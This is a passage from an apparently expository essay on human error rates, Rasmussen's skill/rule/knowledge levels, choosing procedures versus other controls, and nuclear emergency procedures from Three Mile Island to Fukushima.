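Other methods look up an error probability for the kind of task in a collection and then adjust it. *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model* (He and Söffker, 2023) assigned each task in three such collections to one of Rasmussen's levels. The collections came from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the most widely used method in the nuclear industry; the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility; and Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA). Their ranges of error probabilities were as follows.

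| Collection | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.0001 to 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 0.001 to 1 |
| Savannah River | 0.00003 to 0.005 | 0.003 to 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.3 |
| NARA | 0.0001 to 0.006 | 0.001 to 0.02 | 0.006 to 0.2 |

The upper ends of the ranges rise from left to right in every row, which fits the order Hobbs and Williamson found. The ranges also overlap a great deal. In the first two collections, a task with an error probability of 0.004 could belong to any of the three levels.

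The agreement between the rows is limited evidence because the Savannah River collection draws partly on THERP and HCR, so it is not independent of them. He and Söffker also built in some of the result by assigning the levels with eight criteria from Reason, one of which is how often errors occur relative to the opportunities for them. If a low error rate counts towards classing a task as skill-based, the tasks in that class will tend to have low error rates.

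Some of THERP's entries are hard to assign to a level. It gives a probability of 0.3 that people fail to use written maintenance procedures and 0.5 that they fail to use a checklist properly. Working from a procedure or checklist is rule-based by Rasmussen's definition, but both figures are far above the top of the rule-based range in the table. They seem to describe whether people use the document as intended rather than how often they err while following it. An analyst who applies a typical rule-based error rate to a written procedure is therefore assuming that people will use it.

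The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) begins with a list of generic tasks, each with a nominal error probability. Familiar, well-practised tasks start with lower probabilities than unfamiliar ones. This ordering is similar to that of Rasmussen's levels, although HEART's task types do not correspond to them one to one. The table's row for NARA, a later adaptation of HEART for nuclear plants, gives an idea of the range that such a list can cover.

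The analyst then multiplies the nominal probability by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. The factor is (m − 1) × p + 1, where m is the most that the condition could multiply the error probability, and p is the proportion of that effect the analyst thinks is present. Suppose a task has a nominal probability of 0.003, and time pressure could multiply it by up to 11. An analyst who thinks 40% of the effect applies gets a factor of 5 and an estimate of 0.015. Another who thinks 80% applies gets a factor of 9 and an estimate of 0.027. (These numbers are invented.)

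SPAR-H, a simpler method, has just two starting error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. These values again make thinking more error-prone than doing, here by a factor of ten. But the people who compile such tables have read Rasmussen and Reason, and much of their data is expert judgement, so the methods agree partly because specialists share the same expectations.

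### How much weight the numbers can bear

Error estimates for the same action can differ widely between methods. In *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, Kancev and Hausherr (2025) examined 25 emergency actions at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland. They had first estimated every error probability with THERP, then re-estimated only the diagnosis part of each action with HCR/ORE. Two of the estimates fell to about a quarter of their earlier value, while another rose almost twelvefold, from 0.0045 to 0.053. The estimated frequency of reactor core damage fell by about a third.

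Neither set of estimates is a good standard for judging the other. Kancev and Hausherr note that THERP's data consist of judgement and sparse measurements, largely from the 1960s and mostly from outside the nuclear industry. For HCR/ORE, they adjusted the median times for experience, stress and the quality of controls and displays, using the multipliers that EPRI's experiments had not supported. For the action whose estimate rose most, these multipliers lengthened the median time from 60 minutes to about 111.

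Rasmussen's levels also remain in current practice despite the experiments. The software at Gösgen lets an analyst set σ by either the type of action (skill-, rule- or knowledge-based) or the pattern of its cues. Kancev and Hausherr chose the cue pattern, which the NRC's account of the experiments better supports.

With differences this large, a figure such as 0.003 for a particular step is at best a rough indication, and an analyst should check whether a decision would change if the true value were ten times higher or lower. The order of the three levels is better supported. Hobbs and Williamson found it by comparing the number of errors with the number of opportunities for error, and the fitted simulator curves agree with it, although both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. It is reasonable to expect people to err more often when reasoning about a new problem than when applying a known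 rule, and more often when applying a rule than when performing a practised action.

This expectation applies to typical steps, but it will fail for some pairs of steps because the ranges overlap. The error rate alone also does not show which step most needs attention. In the pump example, the operator's first explanation of the vibration is fairly likely to be wrong, but the operator can discard it and try another. Operators seldom make a mistake when turning the outlet valve, but turning the wrong pump's valve may cut off cooling water before anyone notices. To decide which step to focus on, an analyst has to combine the likely error rate with how often people perform the step, the damage an error would do and the chance of correcting it in time.

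## Choosing between a procedure and another control

After an analyst identifies the steps of a job that most need attention, someone must decide how to control them. A procedure is the most familiar control, but it suits some steps much better than others. Contra Costa Health, whose guidance covers hazardous plants in a Californian county, advises sites to develop criteria for when a task warrants a written procedure. Rasmussen's levels are a good starting point for these.

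### What a procedure can add at each level

In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, James Reason sees little need for procedures at the skill-based level. He writes that there is no point in a procedure that tells a skilled tradesperson how to use a screwdriver. When organisations write procedures for such work anyway, they tend to produce general exhortations like "Proceed with due caution", which don't tell the worker to do anything specific.

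Procedures belong mainly at the rule-based level, but Reason warns that they accumulate there. A new technology starts with instructions for doing the job and dealing with foreseeable hazards. After each accident, somebody adds a ban on the actions that contributed to it. Over the years the range of permitted actions shrinks, while the range the job requires may stay the same. Eventually workers may be unable to finish the job without breaking a rule.

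The British Rail rule book prohibited railway shunters from staying between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. They had to wait until the wagons stopped, then get down and couple them. On some wagons, however, the coupling shackle was too short to reach unless the buffers were squeezed together, which happened only at the moment of contact. Shunters therefore stood between the moving wagons, and some were killed every year. A longer shackle might have prevented deaths that another prohibition would not have.

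People work at the knowledge-based level in situations that trainers and procedure writers could not foresee. Reason also includes some hazards that were foreseen but that a person is meeting for the first time. More than once, two people have been inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumped into a pit and collapsed from hydrogen sulphide fumes. The other had learned in training to radio for help and stay out, but jumped in to help and collapsed too. The rule was already good, so rewriting it would achieve little. A locked cover that opens only after a gas test would protect both people without relying on what either remembers in a crisis.

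### Practice, equipment and interlocks

Practice is the natural way to improve skilled action, since people learn smooth movements by repeating them, but it does little to prevent slips. More practice in a single-decker would only have strengthened the habit of the Welsh bus driver who hit the railway bridge.

Equipment design is a better protection. According to Vicente and Rasmussen, traditional ergonomic guidelines, such as laying out and labelling controls clearly, can reduce slips. In the pump example, a differently shaped handle on each pump's outlet valve would make it harder to turn the wrong one. An interlock, a device that blocks an action until some condition holds, could also stop the motor from starting while the outlet valve is open. Like procedures, interlocks require a designer to foresee the dangerous condition. In an unforeseen situation, an interlock may block the action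 that is needed, so the designer should also consider who may override it.

Sometimes a cheap device works better than a rule. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and capsized soon afterwards when water entered the car deck. Shipping regulations already prohibited sailing this way. As Reason recounts, only two officers were available to supervise three widely spaced operations, and the master, who had no direct way of checking the doors, assumed they were shut unless somebody reported otherwise. Management had earlier refused a request for warning lights on the bridge because of the expense. The lights later fitted to other ferries in the fleet cost a few hundred pounds each.

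### How much people use procedures

Even in rule-based work, a procedure controls what people do only if they use it. *CARMAN* describes a questionnaire that Embrey's consultancy distributed to nearly 400 operators and managers in the petrochemical industry. Of the respondents, 80% said they used procedures for tasks they considered critical to quality, and 75% for tasks critical to safety. The figure was 30% for diagnosing problems and 10% for routine tasks. Even where people said they used procedures, only 58% had the text open in front of them while they worked. Embrey multiplied these figures to estimate actual use of the text at 43% for critical tasks, 17% for diagnosis and 6% for routine tasks.

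Reason's better-known summary of the survey differs from Embrey's own paper in some details. Reason gives the number of people as 4,000, combines safety and quality under the 80% figure, and attributes the 10% to maintenance work. Embrey's paper is the safer source, since Reason relied on a personal communication from Embrey.

Survey respondents described their own habits, and some may have overstated their use of safety procedures because they knew they were supposed to follow them. The percentages are shares of people, so they do not show the proportion of jobs in which somebody consulted a procedure. Embrey's multiplication also assumes that people are equally likely to have the text open for every kind of task. The most important limit is that the survey did not measure errors, so it cannot show whether people who worked without the text worked less safely.

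Rasmussen's framework helps interpret the figures. Experienced people would be expected to do routine tasks by skill or from a remembered rule, so low use of procedures in those tasks is unsurprising and may do no harm. Low use in diagnosis is ambiguous, because it could mean that no procedure fitted the problem or that nobody looked for one that did. The quarter of respondents who did not report using procedures for safety-critical tasks are a more obvious concern.

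Many of these people did want something in writing, and over half of the operators and managers kept "Black Books", private notes on how to do particular jobs. They gave several main reasons for not using the official procedures, including that the job wouldn't get done if they followed the text to the letter, that people didn't know a procedure existed, and that they preferred to rely on their own skill and experience. Their favourite remedy was to involve users in designing the procedures.

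Embrey concluded that organisations should match the amount of text to the task. For one group of experienced workers, he drew up a grid that combined three degrees each of criticality, familiarity and complexity. Of its 27 cells, 16 specify no written instructions during the work, eight specify a job aid, such as a checklist or a card of critical temperatures, and only three specify step-by-step instructions. Those three cover tasks that people rarely perform and that are at least moderately critical and complex, so the detailed text goes where workers are least likely to have a rule in memory. In many organisations, Embrey wrote, nearly every cell would specify step-by-step instructions. The grid is a consultant's untested proposal, and trainees would need more support than it provides.

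### Displays that support reasoning

An operator whose procedures have run out needs to understand what the plant is doing. Vicente and Rasmussen designed their approach, ecological interface design, to help with this without making routine work harder. It includes one principle for each level:

- **Skill-based:** operators should be able to act directly on the display, for example with a mouse instead of typed commands. The display should group small items into larger patterns, so that practised operators can combine small movements into longer routines.
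- **Rule-based:** each cue on the display should correspond consistently to one of the constraints that govern the plant, such as a physical law.
- **Knowledge-based:** the display should show how the plant works, from its overall purpose down to its individual parts, so that operators do not have to keep the whole model in their heads.

The rule-based principle addresses what Rasmussen called procedural traps, new situations in which operators apply a familiar rule that no longer works. The Three Mile Island crew fell into one when they relied on the pressurizer gauge. The gauge was normally a good guide to how much water the system held, but the crew did not know that it became unreliable once the water reached boiling conditions and pockets of steam formed. A display that showed directly when the coolant reached boiling conditions would have given them a cue that remained reliable during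 the accident.

For the knowledge-based principle, designers use an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same plant at several levels. In a process plant, the levels from top to bottom are usually the plant's purpose, its flows of mass and energy, its general functions, its components, and their appearance and location. Each level serves the one above it, so an operator can move up to find out what a pump is for, or down to find out which parts are doing the pumping.

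Such a display can reveal a fault that nobody foresaw, because a fault breaks at least one of the relationships that hold when the plant is working properly. Suppose a tank receives 10 litres of water a second and sends out 8. It should gain 2 litres a second, so if its level stays constant, 2 litres a second must be escaping somewhere. An operator who can see both flows and the level can work this out even if no designer thought of that leak, but not if the display leaves out one of the flows.

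Incomplete displays can do harm as well. Vicente and Rasmussen cite experiments in which people estimated the chances of different failures from a diagram with some of the possible causes missing. People tended to neglect the missing causes, even when told to consider things the diagram did not show, and technical experts did the same. In a study of management decisions, people given a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people given none. A troubleshooting sheet that lists three causes of vibration may have a similar effect on an operator facing a fourth.

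The first test of the approach used a simulated system of two water reservoirs. Participants watched it run for under half a minute and then said what was wrong, if anything. They diagnosed faults better with a display that included the higher levels of the hierarchy than with one that showed only component settings and goal variables, but mainly people with theoretical expertise benefited. Participants also did not have to control the system.

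Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) later ran a more realistic test at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, reported in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. Six licensed crews from a nuclear plant worked in a full-scale simulator of their plant. Procedures could resolve the problem in only half the scenarios. Ecological displays had a marked advantage over conventional plant diagrams when operators were monitoring for an unanticipated event, before the first alarm. They made no difference in the other conditions, including after the alarm, when crews had to deal with an event that no procedure covered.

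This supports using such displays to help people notice that something unusual is happening. It is weaker evidence that they help people solve the problem, although six crews are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The scoring may also have affected the result, because an expert awarded points for actions that matched a solution written in advance. An operator who found an unexpected but effective remedy might have scored badly. To build these displays, designers must first understand the plant's constraints, and there may be no sensor for some of the quantities involved.

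### From process control to output control

An organisation also has to decide how closely to direct the people doing the work. Reason describes a range from process control to output control. Under process control, central management uses rules and procedures to prescribe how people should work. Under output control, the organisation sets goals, monitors results and leaves front-line staff largely free to choose the means. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, describe a similar division in the wider literature between rules imposed from above and rules that expert operators adapt to their circumstances.

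Output control depends on good decisions by someone close to the work. Reason's model is the German army's mission system, in which junior commanders could pursue the organisation's goals with or without specific orders. The industrial equivalent is a first-line supervisor who can direct the work when safety procedures are missing or don't apply. The supervisor needs wide hands-on experience, the workforce's respect and management's backing. People who work alone must rely on their own judgement, so Reason would train them to recognise hazards and assess risks. Reason, Parker and Lawton (1998), in *Organizational controls and safety*, also recommend relying more on these social and self-controls, because prescriptive procedures have unavoidable limits.

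Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform that casts some doubt on whether stricter policing would make process control work better. Four factors explained 64% of the variation in rule-breaking: people's expectation that they would break rules, their opportunities to work differently, their confidence in their own skill, and the quality of planning. A model based on supervision and punishment explained only 20%, and combining the two raised the total to 67%. Reason concludes that stricter supervision would bring only marginal improvement.

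Two problems weaken the comparison. Asking people how likely they are to break rules comes close to measuring the outcome itself, which would inflate the 64%. Supervision may also have varied little on a single platform, in which case it could not explain much of the variation in the outcome, however important it is.

### Action rules, process rules and performance goals

Hale and Swuste's 1998 distinction between three kinds of rule makes it easier to choose a point on Reason's range. *Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, applies the distinction to both company rules and government regulations. An action rule prescribes what to do, such as wearing an approved hard hat on a construction site. A process rule prescribes how to arrive at a decision, such as carrying out a risk assessment before any new task. A performance goal states the result and leaves the means open. It can be as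 vague as "drive safely" or as exact as limiting a factory's mercury releases to 200 tons a year.

However an organisation phrases its rules, someone has to decide on a specific action. With an action rule, the rule-maker decides in advance and at a distance, while a performance goal leaves the decision to the person facing the risk, who needs the time, motivation, competence and authority to make it on the spot. Companies that are short of these often prefer to be told what to do. Small businesses tend to ask for clear and simple action rules, and often ignore process rules or follow only the parts that seem like common sense.

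Hale and colleagues postulate when to use action rules, process rules or goals. Action rules are attractive when there is little time to decide, as in an emergency, and when many people have to predict each other's behaviour, such as which side of the road others will drive on. Inspectors can also check compliance without waiting for an accident. But it takes many action rules to cover a wide range of activities, and each has exceptions, some of which may make following the rule dangerous. Goals and process rules have fewer exceptions but give less certainty about what to do.

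These postulates summarise a literature, but there is little direct evidence for them. Hale and colleagues found few studies comparing good and bad regulations. One, of electrical utilities, linked flexible environmental regulations to higher productivity and inflexible ones to lower productivity, but productivity is not a measure of safety. A research centre at an American university commissioned their paper, which responded to complaints about the burden of regulation and so emphasises the drawbacks of detailed rules.

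### Rules for work that no procedure covers

The distinction between action rules and process rules matters most for knowledge-based work. Nobody can write an action rule for an unforeseen fault, but a writer can base a process rule on how far the investigation has got, because it is foreseeable that an investigation may get stuck.

In the vibrating pump example, a rule could require the operator to keep the pump off and call the duty engineer if none of the three listed causes explains the vibration. Another could allow only the engineer to restart it. A third could require the operator to write down each explanation they considered, how they tested it and what they found. None of these rules refers to a missing pipe support, and they would apply just as well to a cause nobody has thought of yet.

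Each rule addresses a known weakness in people's reasoning. People tend to repeat familiar remedies, so a limit on attempts forces them to stop cleaning the strainer and think. Reasoning is slow, and stopping the pump gives them time for it. People often fail to notice their own mistaken diagnoses, so it helps to bring in a colleague who has not yet settled on an explanation. That colleague can use the written record to check the reasoning, and the procedure writer can use it to write a new rule if the same fault appears again.

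A rule about when to stop requires some foresight, because the writer has to know that stopping is safe. Switching off a cooling-water pump protects the pump but may overheat whatever it cools, and an aircraft crew cannot stop in mid-flight. In such cases the writer has to specify a state that people can hold safely while they think, such as running a standby pump. Consulting someone also takes time, so a rule that requires it should state what the operator may do if nobody answers.

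### Discretion, error and responsibility

One objection to relying on judgement is that people will often judge badly. Error rates appear to be highest at the knowledge-based level, and Reason's impression is that even the best troubleshooters are right only about half the time. Embrey argues that most passengers on an aircraft over Heathrow at rush hour would rather trust the procedures than an individual controller's creativity.

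Discretion can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) observe that accident investigators often start by checking whether anybody broke a safety rule, since a breach gives them a prima facie case for assigning responsibility. It is much harder to show that somebody failed to "drive safely", and vague goals can leave legal loopholes.

The objection is right wherever somebody could write a rule that fits. Leaving the kidney patient's dose to the junior doctor's discretion, for example, would be negligent. But in an unforeseen situation, the alternatives to judgement are doing nothing or using the nearest available procedure. Using the nearest procedure risks mistaken compliance, where people follow a procedure that doesn't fit and the result is bad. Being right half the time may also be tolerable if people can discover an error and try again. Reason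 notes that the outcome of improvising depends largely on how forgiving the situation is, and a well-chosen rule about stopping can make it more forgiving.

An investigator can check whether people followed a process rule nearly as easily as whether they wore a hard hat. It should be clear who had the authority to decide, whom they consulted, when they stopped the work and what reasons they recorded. Detailed action rules can hide responsibility too. A shunter crushed between two wagons had broken the rules, and that breach draws attention away from whoever kept wagons with short shackles in service.

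People may still satisfy a process rule only on paper, for example by filling in the risk assessment after the job is finished. To prevent this, somebody who understands the work has to read the records and question them. Hale and colleagues suggest that companies with extensive action rules may be less willing to invest in experts who can deal with exceptional risks, so these companies may have nobody who can check the records in this way.

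The following table lists suitable controls for each level, along with a typical misuse.

| Level | Suitable control | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Practice, clear layout and labelling, and interlocks or warning lights where a slip could do serious damage | Writing reminders to take care, or step-by-step text for movements that people make without thinking |
| Rule-based | Procedures, checklists and other job aids, with the most detail for tasks that are rare, complex and dangerous | Adding a prohibition after every accident until nobody can finish the job within the rules |
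| Knowledge-based | Performance goals, experienced people with the authority to decide, process rules about consulting, stopping and recording, and displays that show how the system works | Forcing an unforeseen event into the nearest procedure, or setting a vague goal for people who lack the knowledge, time or authority to meet it |

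## Writing procedures for events nobody listed

A rule to stop a pump when it vibrates too much works whatever is causing the vibration. Since the early 1980s, nuclear engineers have written emergency procedures for whole reactors on a similar principle. Most of this work was prompted by the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where none of the operators' several procedures fitted what was happening.

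### What the operators at Three Mile Island saw

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The steam generators remove heat from the reactor's cooling water, so the water became hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer to let off the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping through it. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

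Emergency pumps started automatically and injected more water. The operators then saw the water level in the pressurizer rise. In normal operation the pressurizer is the only part of the cooling circuit that contains steam, so its level shows how much water the whole circuit holds. With the valve open, the level was no longer a reliable measure. Water flowed up into the pressurizer towards the opening, and the fall in pressure let water elsewhere in the circuit boil. The steam pushed still more water into the pressurizer. The level therefore rose while the circuit was losing water, and the reactor had no gauge for the water around the core.

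The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. So they cut back the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before somebody closed a second valve in the same line and stopped the leak. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

Mr. Frederick's colleague Mr. Faust told Congress that several procedures had seemed possible and that "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by", an example of the rule-based loop that Reason's model predicts.

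The people who wrote Three Mile Island's procedures had not foreseen the accident, but others had. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A September 1977 incident at one of those plants, Davis-Besse, shared several features with the later accident. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the company warned that operators needed more precise instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility, also asked how operators might respond if the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on to its customers.

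One more instruction might therefore have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, and the accident does not prove that procedures could not have helped. But that instruction would not have helped operators handle the next combination of faults that nobody had listed.

### Procedures that begin with a diagnosis

Before the accident, nuclear plants relied on event-based procedures. *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985), a review by experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains how these worked. The designers' safety report analysed a list of single events that could start an accident, such as a broken steam pipe or the loss of the electricity supply, and each event had its own procedure. When something went wrong, the operators compared the main readings with the list, decided which event had occurred, and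 followed its procedure.

A procedure written for a specific event works very well if the diagnosis is right, because the writer can choose the best actions for that event in advance. If the diagnosis is wrong, the crew carries out actions meant for a different accident. The operators diagnosed the event once, at the beginning, when they had the least information, and the procedure included no regular points for reconsidering the diagnosis.

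Combinations of faults greatly increase the number of procedures needed. A hypothetical safety report with 20 single events needs 20 procedures, but those events can form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, even before accounting for the plant's earlier operating state or which safety systems might fail to respond. Real plants showed the beginnings of this growth. For one type of pressurised water reactor, breaks in the steam-side pipes alone had 20 entry signals leading to 11 procedures, depending on where the leak was and what else had failed.

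The IAEA experts regarded such combinations as realistic possibilities. Operating experience and simulator tests had shown that real events often differed from the analysed ones, even when they were no more severe than the accidents the plant was designed to withstand. For example, the plant might already be in an unusual state when the event began, or a protection system might behave differently than its designers had predicted.

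### Procedures that begin with safety functions

A crew can usually protect a reactor without knowing how it reached its present state, much as a doctor can treat a patient for shock before finding the cause. After Three Mile Island, engineers in several countries used this idea to develop three closely related kinds of procedure. A symptom-oriented procedure links each reading directly to an action. A function-oriented procedure groups readings by the safety function they relate to, such as cooling the core. A state-oriented procedure combines all the readings into one description of the plant's state and gives the actions for each possible state. Engineers often call all three symptom-based.

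*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2*, a 1985 document from a plant in Alabama, describes one such system in detail. It starts from the three physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel with its metal cladding, the reactor's cooling circuit, and the containment building. As long as all three are intact, the plant does not endanger anyone outside. Keeping them intact after a shutdown requires six critical safety functions, which the plant ranks in the following order.

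| Rank | Critical safety function | What the crew has to maintain | Main readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | The nuclear chain reaction stays shut down | Reactor power and how fast it is changing |
| 2 | Core cooling | Enough cooling water reaches the fuel to remove its heat | Coolant pressure, temperature where water leaves the core |
| 3 | Heat sink | The steam generators can take heat from the coolant | Steam generator pressure and level, flow of auxiliary feedwater |
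| 4 | Integrity | The reactor vessel and cooling circuit stay within safe combinations of pressure and temperature | Coolant pressure and temperatures |
| 5 | Containment | The containment building stays intact | Pressure, radiation and water level inside the building |
| 6 | Inventory | The amount of coolant stays within normal limits | Pressurizer level, temperature at the top of the reactor vessel |

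The order mostly follows the barriers from the inside outwards. A continuing chain reaction comes first because it can produce more heat than the safety systems can remove, which threatens every barrier. The two cooling functions come next because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a shutdown and can soon damage it. Inventory comes last because it covers only cases where the core has enough water but the amount is outside the usual range.

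For each function, the operator works through a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no checks such as whether reactor power is below 5%. Every path ends in a colour. Green means the function is satisfied. Yellow means it is not fully satisfied and the operator may act, orange calls for prompt action, and red calls for immediate action. Each ending that is not green is marked with the number of the procedure for restoring that function.

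Colour takes precedence over rank. Suppose the trees show orange for heat sink, red for containment and yellow for inventory. The crew deals with containment first, then heat sink, then inventory, even though heat sink ranks above containment. If core cooling also turns red, the crew deals with it first, because it ranks above containment and both are red.

The IAEA experts described how a crew uses such trees during an emergency:

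1. One person, who may have no other part in running the plant, works through the trees one at a time and starts again after the last.
2. When a tree shows that a function is lost or threatened, that person turns to the restoration procedure for the function and for the type and severity of the threat.
3. The crew stops any event-based procedure it has been following and restores the function.
4. Once the function is safe, the crew diagnoses the event afresh and continues with an event-based procedure, which may differ from the one it left.

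Event-based procedures remain in use because they give the best recovery when the diagnosis is correct. The trees protect the plant while the crew is unsure, and they expose a wrong diagnosis if a safety function deteriorates. At plants in one country, a shift technical advisor monitored the state of the plant while the operators followed the event-based procedure, and could order them to stop using it when certain criteria were met. Point Lepreau, a Canadian plant, made the same division. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues describe its two tracks of procedures in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*: one covers upsets with a recognised cause, and the other relies on critical safety parameters.

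The Farley system relies on the pressurizer gauge much less than the Three Mile Island crew did. The pressurizer level appears only in the tree for inventory, the lowest-ranked function, and the operator reads it together with a temperature. To judge core cooling, the operator checks the coolant's pressure and temperature. Water at a given pressure boils at a known temperature, so these two readings show how close the coolant is to boiling. The Three Mile Island crew had instruments that could have shown boiling early in the accident. A procedure based on them would probably have led the crew to restore the flow of water, even if nobody had yet thought of the relief valve. This comparison is made in hindsight, and the engineers who developed these systems had studied the accident.

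### What the writer still has to foresee

The writer of an event-based procedure has to foresee the cause of an accident, while the writer of a symptom-based one has to foresee the ways in which the plant can be endangered, which are far fewer. Fuel overheats because it produces too much heat or because the plant removes too little, whatever combination of broken pipes and failed pumps caused it. An accident that nobody foresaw can therefore still put the plant in a state that the procedure covers. In Rasmussen's terms, the writer has turned the urgent part of a knowledge-based problem into rule-based work, and the crew can reason about the cause afterwards.

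The experts convened by the IAEA concluded that the new procedures should "enable operators to face any kind of event", including events the plant was not designed for. This was too optimistic because, according to the same review, the procedures cover unanticipated events only as far as the remaining equipment allows. A restoration procedure can list several ways of getting water into a reactor, but all of them may need a pump, a source of power and an open path.

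The list of dangers also has limits. The six functions at Farley apply only when the crew intends the reactor to be shut down, and they protect only the three barriers around the reactor. A plant also keeps used fuel in a storage pool that needs cooling, and someone who relied on the six functions alone would not be watching the pool. The Farley document acknowledges this kind of limit and argues that a set of functions has to be complete only within its intended scope, but an accident may extend beyond that scope.

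Similar readings can also have different causes that need different responses. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, which the consultancy Wood-Leaver and Associates wrote after the American industry had begun to change its procedures, accepts that the symptom-based approach can work in theory. But it warns that accidents that share symptoms could leave operators with an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response.

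When a steam generator tube bursts, the coolant pressure falls, as in other leaks, and adding water helps to keep the core covered. But the water is escaping into the steam side of the plant, from which radioactive material can reach the open air. Keeping the coolant at high pressure drives more water through the leak, so the crew needs to know where the water is going. One of the early symptom-based sets that the IAEA review describes had five procedures for the first phase of an accident. Four dealt with general conditions, such as coolant too close to boiling, and the fifth dealt with a specific event, a burst steam generator tube.

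Crews still have to think when they use such procedures. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) found that even crews with these procedures had to work out parts of the situation for themselves during simulated emergencies.

Event-based procedures are still no better for unlisted events, because they need the same equipment and instruments and also a correct diagnosis. Unlike the writer of an event-based procedure, the writer of a symptom-based one can search systematically for the reasons it might fail, by asking which dangers the functions leave out, which readings each decision depends on, and which accidents would look alike on those readings.

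### Guidelines for a damaged core

Emergency operating procedures at nuclear plants aim to prevent fuel damage. If they fail, most plants switch to severe accident management guidelines. The IAEA's safety guide *Accident Management Programmes for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) distinguishes these guidelines, which apply when serious fuel damage is imminent or has begun, from emergency operating procedures.

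The priority changes at the same point. Before it, the crew tries to stop the accident from getting worse and preserve all the fundamental safety functions. After it, the IAEA guide explains, the priority is to protect the remaining barriers, especially the containment building, limit the release of radioactive material, and return to a stable state as far as possible. An operator who kept putting the core first might use water or power that was now needed more for the containment.

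Choosing an action also becomes harder, because many actions that reduce one danger increase another:

- Opening a vent lowers the pressure in the containment and may keep it from bursting, but it releases radioactive gas.
- Water cools very hot fuel, but it also turns to steam, which raises the pressure, and reacts with the metal cladding to produce hydrogen, which can explode.
- Spraying water into the containment condenses steam and so lowers the pressure. However, the steam may have been diluting the hydrogen enough to keep it from burning.

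A writer can foresee these conflicts but not how to settle them in a particular accident. Whether to vent now or wait an hour may depend on how much hydrogen has collected, how strong the containment still is, which way the wind is blowing and whether people nearby have left. Engineers know less about how a damaged core behaves than how an intact one does, and heat and radiation may have ruined the instruments that would show its condition.

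For these reasons the guidelines generally leave the choice to a technical support team outside the control room. Its members can compare readings, estimate what each action would do, and weigh the harm against the benefit. The control room operators then carry out the chosen action. The guidelines are closer to process rules than to action rules, since they list possible strategies, the likely side effects of each, and the conditions to check before and after using it.

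Leaving the response to the team's judgement gives the hardest decisions to people who are tired, frightened and short of information. A fixed rule, such as venting at a stated pressure, would be quicker, so there is good reason to settle some decisions beforehand. A writer can set a pressure at which the team must consider venting, or must act unless it has a specific reason to wait. The case for prescribing the whole response is weaker, because a rule that ignores the hydrogen or the people downwind could turn a controlled release into a much worse one. Moving the decision out of the control room also helps, because the people making it are then not handling alarms at the same time.

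### What happened at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a very large earthquake off the coast of Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down, and diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled the generators for these reactors and, at two of the reactors, the batteries that powered the instruments and controls. All three cores melted over the following days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several reactor buildings.

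The plant had symptom-based emergency procedures and instructions for severe accidents. Operators did not need these documents to know that the cores required cooling, but they lacked the readings to judge each reactor's condition and the electrical power to do much about it. In the control room for Units 1 and 2, workers connected car batteries to instruments to restore a few readings.

One of the recovered readings was wrong. On the first evening, a gauge at Unit 1 showed water above the top of the fuel when the level had already fallen well below it. The gauge compared the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a separate column of water, and heat had boiled some of that column away. As at Three Mile Island, the water-level gauge became unreliable in the conditions in which the crew most needed it. A status tree that used this reading would have led them to the wrong colour.

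Engineers had considered much of the hazard at Fukushima long before the accident. The 1985 IAEA review gives an example list of events for one design of pressurised water reactor, a different type from Fukushima's. The list includes the loss of all electricity from both the grid and the diesel generators, and separately the loss of all cooling water. But the plant's plans did not provide for the loss of generators, batteries and seawater cooling together, at several reactors, for days, which is the kind of unlikely combination that Reason describes.

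Staff faced different difficulties with the guidelines for severe accidents. Managers in the plant's emergency centre wrongly believed for hours that a backup cooling system at Unit 1 was running, because information from the control room did not reach them or they misunderstood it. Workers did not manage to vent the containment there until the afternoon of 12 March, partly because they had to open valves without normal power and in high radiation. That evening a company official at the prime minister's office told the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into the reactor. Yoshida pretended to agree but kept the pumping going. A support team can weigh its options well and still fail if it has the wrong information, no means of acting, or no clear authority to decide.

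The reactors also affected one another. The explosion at Unit 1 damaged a power cable that workers had just laid to Unit 2, and the explosion at Unit 3 two days later damaged hoses they had prepared for pumping seawater into Unit 2. A procedure written for one reactor would not normally allow for this, nor would a support team staffed for only one.

### Changes since Fukushima and current practice

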